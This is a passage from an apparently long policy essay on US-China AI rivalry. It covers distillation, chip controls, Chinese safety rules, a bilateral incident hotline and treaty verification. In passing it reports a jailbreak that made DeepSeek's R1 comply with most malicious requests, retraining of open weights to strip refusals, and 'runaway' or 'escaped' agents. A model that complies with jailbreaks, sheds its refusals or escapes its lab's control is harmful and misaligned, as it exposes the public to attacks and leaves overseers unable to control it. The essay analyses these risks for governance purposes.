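where G is the gap counted in that way, v is the American speed, u is the Chinese speed without copying and c is the strength of copying. The lead in time is G / v, because by then China covers the gap at the same speed as America. With America at full speed, G is (1 − 0.4) / 0.1, or 6, and the lead is six months. If America slows by 30%, G falls to (0.7 − 0.4) / 0.1, or 3, which takes 4.3 months to cover at the slower speed (3 / 0.7). The table shows the lead in time that each policy eventually produces, or how long the lead lasts if America stops.

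| What America does | Copying as now | Copying cut by half |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at full speed | 6 months | 12 months |
| Slows by 30% | 4.3 months | 8.6 months |
| Stops completely | China catches up after about 9 months | China catches up after about 18 months |

In this example, if America slows by 30%, Chinese labs move closer and then slow by 30% as well, without overtaking it. If America stops completely, they catch up, but it takes them longer than the original six months. The AI Futures Project uses similar reasoning to estimate that China would need about a year to catch up with a halted America.

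The right-hand column supports Anthropic's position. If America cut copying by half, it could slow down by 30% and still end up with a longer lead in time than it has now, and the same lead in capability. But the lead would grow slowly. Twenty months after the cut, with America at full speed, it would still be a little under ten months. People who expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 can't count on the full benefit by then.

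### What Chinese labs and regulators do about frontier risk

China already requires a check that American federal law doesn't. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must assess the service's security and register its algorithm with the internet regulator before offering it to the public. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should test for 31 listed risks, and a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions.

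Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023, but Beijing did not let it open Ernie to the general public until the end of August. The government was willing to hold back a leading company while companies elsewhere rushed to compete with ChatGPT. But its main concern was political content, and its 2023 rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally, so they would not have applied to an accident like the attack on Hugging Face.

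On catastrophic risks, the authorities have relied more on guidance. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons, but it isn't binding.

The closest Chinese equivalent to an American lab's safety framework came from a state-backed research institute. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. When the laboratory tested recent models, it found that none crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, and the researchers could not rule out that models had also crossed the yellow lines for biological and chemical risks.

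Chinese companies have also made safety commitments. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of domestic commitments that December. But none of the 12 safety frameworks that Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded in 2025 came from a Chinese company. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers.

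Some safety results for Chinese models are poor. When CAISI used a common jailbreak on a 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, the model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic chose these figures to support its case, and the model is now old. Musk's xAI also failed the same safety index as DeepSeek, so the contrast isn't purely national. Still, Chinese labs have disclosed much less about dangerous capabilities than the leading American labs, so outsiders have little reason to expect Chinese labs to use an American pause to become more careful.

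### How open-weight models weaken other companies' safeguards

A company that sells access to a model can screen requests, close accounts and fix safeguards that fail, but once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for copies that people run themselves. Anyone with enough computing power can retrain a copy to remove its refusals. DeepSeek acknowledged this danger when it published its R1 research in *Nature* in September 2025.

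An American lab's safeguards therefore prevent an attack only until an open-weight model can help with it equally well. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between the best closed and open models, which gives a rough idea of how long that takes. The gap may be longer for a particular skill, and four months can be valuable if defenders use them to repair software, as Project Glasswing's partners did. A delay that short is much less useful against biological weapons, because nobody can develop and distribute new vaccines that fast.

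Bessent says people are already using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and he calls the American lead the best defence, according to AsiaOne. A lead helps defenders who have access to the better model, but it doesn't stop attackers from using the weaker ones. Faster American progress also gives Chinese labs more to distil.

Chinese developers have good reasons to publish weights. In Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), a Beijing researcher argues that open models challenge the "technological and price monopoly" of a few American firms. The article cites Hugging Face figures that put Chinese models at 41% of the site's downloads, and says nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies opposed possible American restrictions on them. Open weights also let independent researchers test a model without its maker's permission. Anthropic thinks Chinese labs are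 starting to keep their best models private, which would make those models harder for attackers to misuse but harder for outsiders to examine.

### Beijing's answer to the calls for a slowdown

Two days after Amodei's September essay, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about his view that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance, but he took no position on a slower pace.

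Global Times, a state-run newspaper, went further on September 18 and accused the American companies of trying to maintain their market dominance. Zhang Xiaorong, who heads a technology research institute in Beijing, told the paper that the companies wanted to turn a short technical lead into lasting barriers for other firms. Liu Dian of Fudan University said large companies could afford audits and safety tests more easily than newcomers. Global Times also noted that Amodei's essay appeared the day after the press reported Anthropic's plans for an enormous share sale, and that Anthropic had not slowed its own work.

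Sacks had made much the same accusation, so it isn't unique to Beijing. Part of it is now out of date, since Anthropic postponed a training run in November. The complaint about China's place in the plan is harder to answer. Amodei asked for continued chip controls and stronger action against distillation, but also wanted similar limits on China's pace of development. Beijing could see that as a request to accept second place permanently. Amodei can reply that America can't safely slow down without some protection for its lead. Both points are reasonable, so an agreement would probably have to offer China something in return for its restraint.

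The Chinese government has publicly acknowledged the risk. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, he called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to the state news agency's report, Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. Such a call is easy to make, and neither leader mentioned slowing development in that account.

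### The hotline

The most concrete result of the year's diplomacy is the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September, during Xi's state visit to Washington. The two countries also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026) and to sign a memorandum on communication between their militaries in a crisis (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

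A near miss may have helped the AI talks between the United States and China. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Wang Zhiyuan, 2026), a Chinese commentary, relays a CNN report that an American military analyst used a chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot misidentified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran, and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. CNN published the story on September 18, and negotiators discussed AI two days later. Neither government has connected the two events, so the link is a guess based on the dates.

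The hotline could help in a case like that, or if runaway agents from one country attacked computers in the other. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on the main risks, including agents that escape control. But by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the hotline or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

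Chinese commentators have noticed the same gaps. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, wanted the November talks to settle what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin after the Shenzhen meeting that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026).

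Bessent had expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. The main agreement he announced afterwards was about keeping humans involved in military decisions. That could prevent a disaster, but it doesn't limit what an AI company may build. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### How chip controls buy time and harden rivalry

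Wang Zhiyuan notes that the negotiators kept chip controls off the September agenda. The United States then tightened the controls with a rule that took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). This closes much of the legal gap Anthropic had complained about.

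Such a rule could leave Moonshot further behind the frontier. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the lab expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas Nvidia chips entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026). Suppose each Moonshot model is four months behind the frontier when it comes out and falls another month behind every month until the next one. Moonshot would then be seven months behind on average with a release every six months (4 + 6/2), and ten months behind with one a year (4 + 12/2). The effect could be smaller if Moonshot found other chips, or larger because a lab with fewer chips would probably also release weaker models.

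Three extra months would help American labs a good deal if they wanted to slow down, but would not improve safety if they used the time to race one another.

The harms of chip controls build up more gradually. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that the controls have made China more determined to build its own supply chain, led it to retaliate by restricting critical minerals, and blocked progress towards international safety rules. The essay also quotes Amodei's 2017 warning that an American–Chinese race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". The most serious risk it describes is that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made, if it thought American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough.

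Anthropic replies that China's drive for its own chips began years before the controls. That is true, but the controls may still have strengthened it. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best that America will license for sale to them, while they try to develop their own. If they succeed, Washington will lose its main way to slow them down and something valuable to offer in a deal.

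The events of 2026 count against the claim that chip controls make talks impossible. On September 8 American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, and China still agreed to the dialogue that month. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that chip controls remained a major dispute after the November meeting. But continuing to talk during a dispute over chips is much easier than letting the other side's inspectors into a data centre.

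### What a mutual slowdown would have to verify

Neither country would slow down for long on trust alone. How hard it is to catch cheating depends on what the two sides promise.

| Promise | What the other side must check | How feasible it is |
|---|---|---|
| To test models before release | Whether the tests were done and were good enough | Fairly easy, especially for open-weight models, which anyone can test again |
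| To limit the size of training runs | Where the large clusters are and what they compute | Possible with inspectors, though the tools are immature |
| To wait before using a new model for AI research | How staff use models inside the company | Very hard without access to internal records |
| To stop looking for better algorithms | What researchers are working on | Close to impossible to check fully |

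Large data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city and satellites can see them. But satellite images don't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. The developer would later hand over its training records, and inspectors would rerun parts of the recorded training to check whether the results matched the snapshots.

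Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a country declares 500,000 chips and secretly uses 1% of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors check 300 at random, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the offending chips (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But this method can't find undeclared chips. Smuggling makes declarations less reliable, and so will Chinese factories whose output no American company can count.

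In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. They conclude that governments could eventually verify rules for large-scale AI, but many of the devices don't exist yet or still need testing against people determined to cheat. Inspectors would also have to learn what a computing cluster was doing without stealing the model on it.

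The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues needs nearly everything in the table. A more modest deal could start with the first row, since Bessent already wants to discuss testing before release and violations would be fairly easy to detect. But such a deal would do little about the dangers of models that companies use only internally, and those dangers may be the most important.

### What companies can contribute

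Companies can make distillation harder, though they can't trade chip controls for inspections or compel a Chinese lab to keep a promise. In the invented example, making distillation harder added more to the American lead than a 30% slowdown took away. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges, which is fewer than 700 per fake account, and a busy programmer might legitimately have that many. Companies therefore have to look for patterns across many accounts, and they will catch more of them if they share what they find. Better protection for model weights also helps preserve the lead, because anyone who steals the weights doesn't need to distil the model.

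An American lab that delays a release also delays when others can start copying the model. Anthropic's pause in general releases may therefore slow Chinese labs slightly, at least for abilities that other companies don't already sell.

Labs can share safety methods without sharing capabilities. Chinese developers that publish few results for biological risks could use a good test for those risks, and everyone would benefit from safeguards that still work after a model is retrained. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so companies would have to choose carefully what to publish.

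American labs can also help make verification practical. The METR team inside Anthropic is learning how an outsider can check a lab's internal work without leaking its secrets. An inspector from a rival government would face far more suspicion than METR does, but would need many of the same records and procedures. American labs could invite engineers to test monitoring devices on their clusters before any treaty requires such devices. The hotline also depends on companies, because officials can't warn Beijing about escaped agents until the lab that lost control of them tells Washington.
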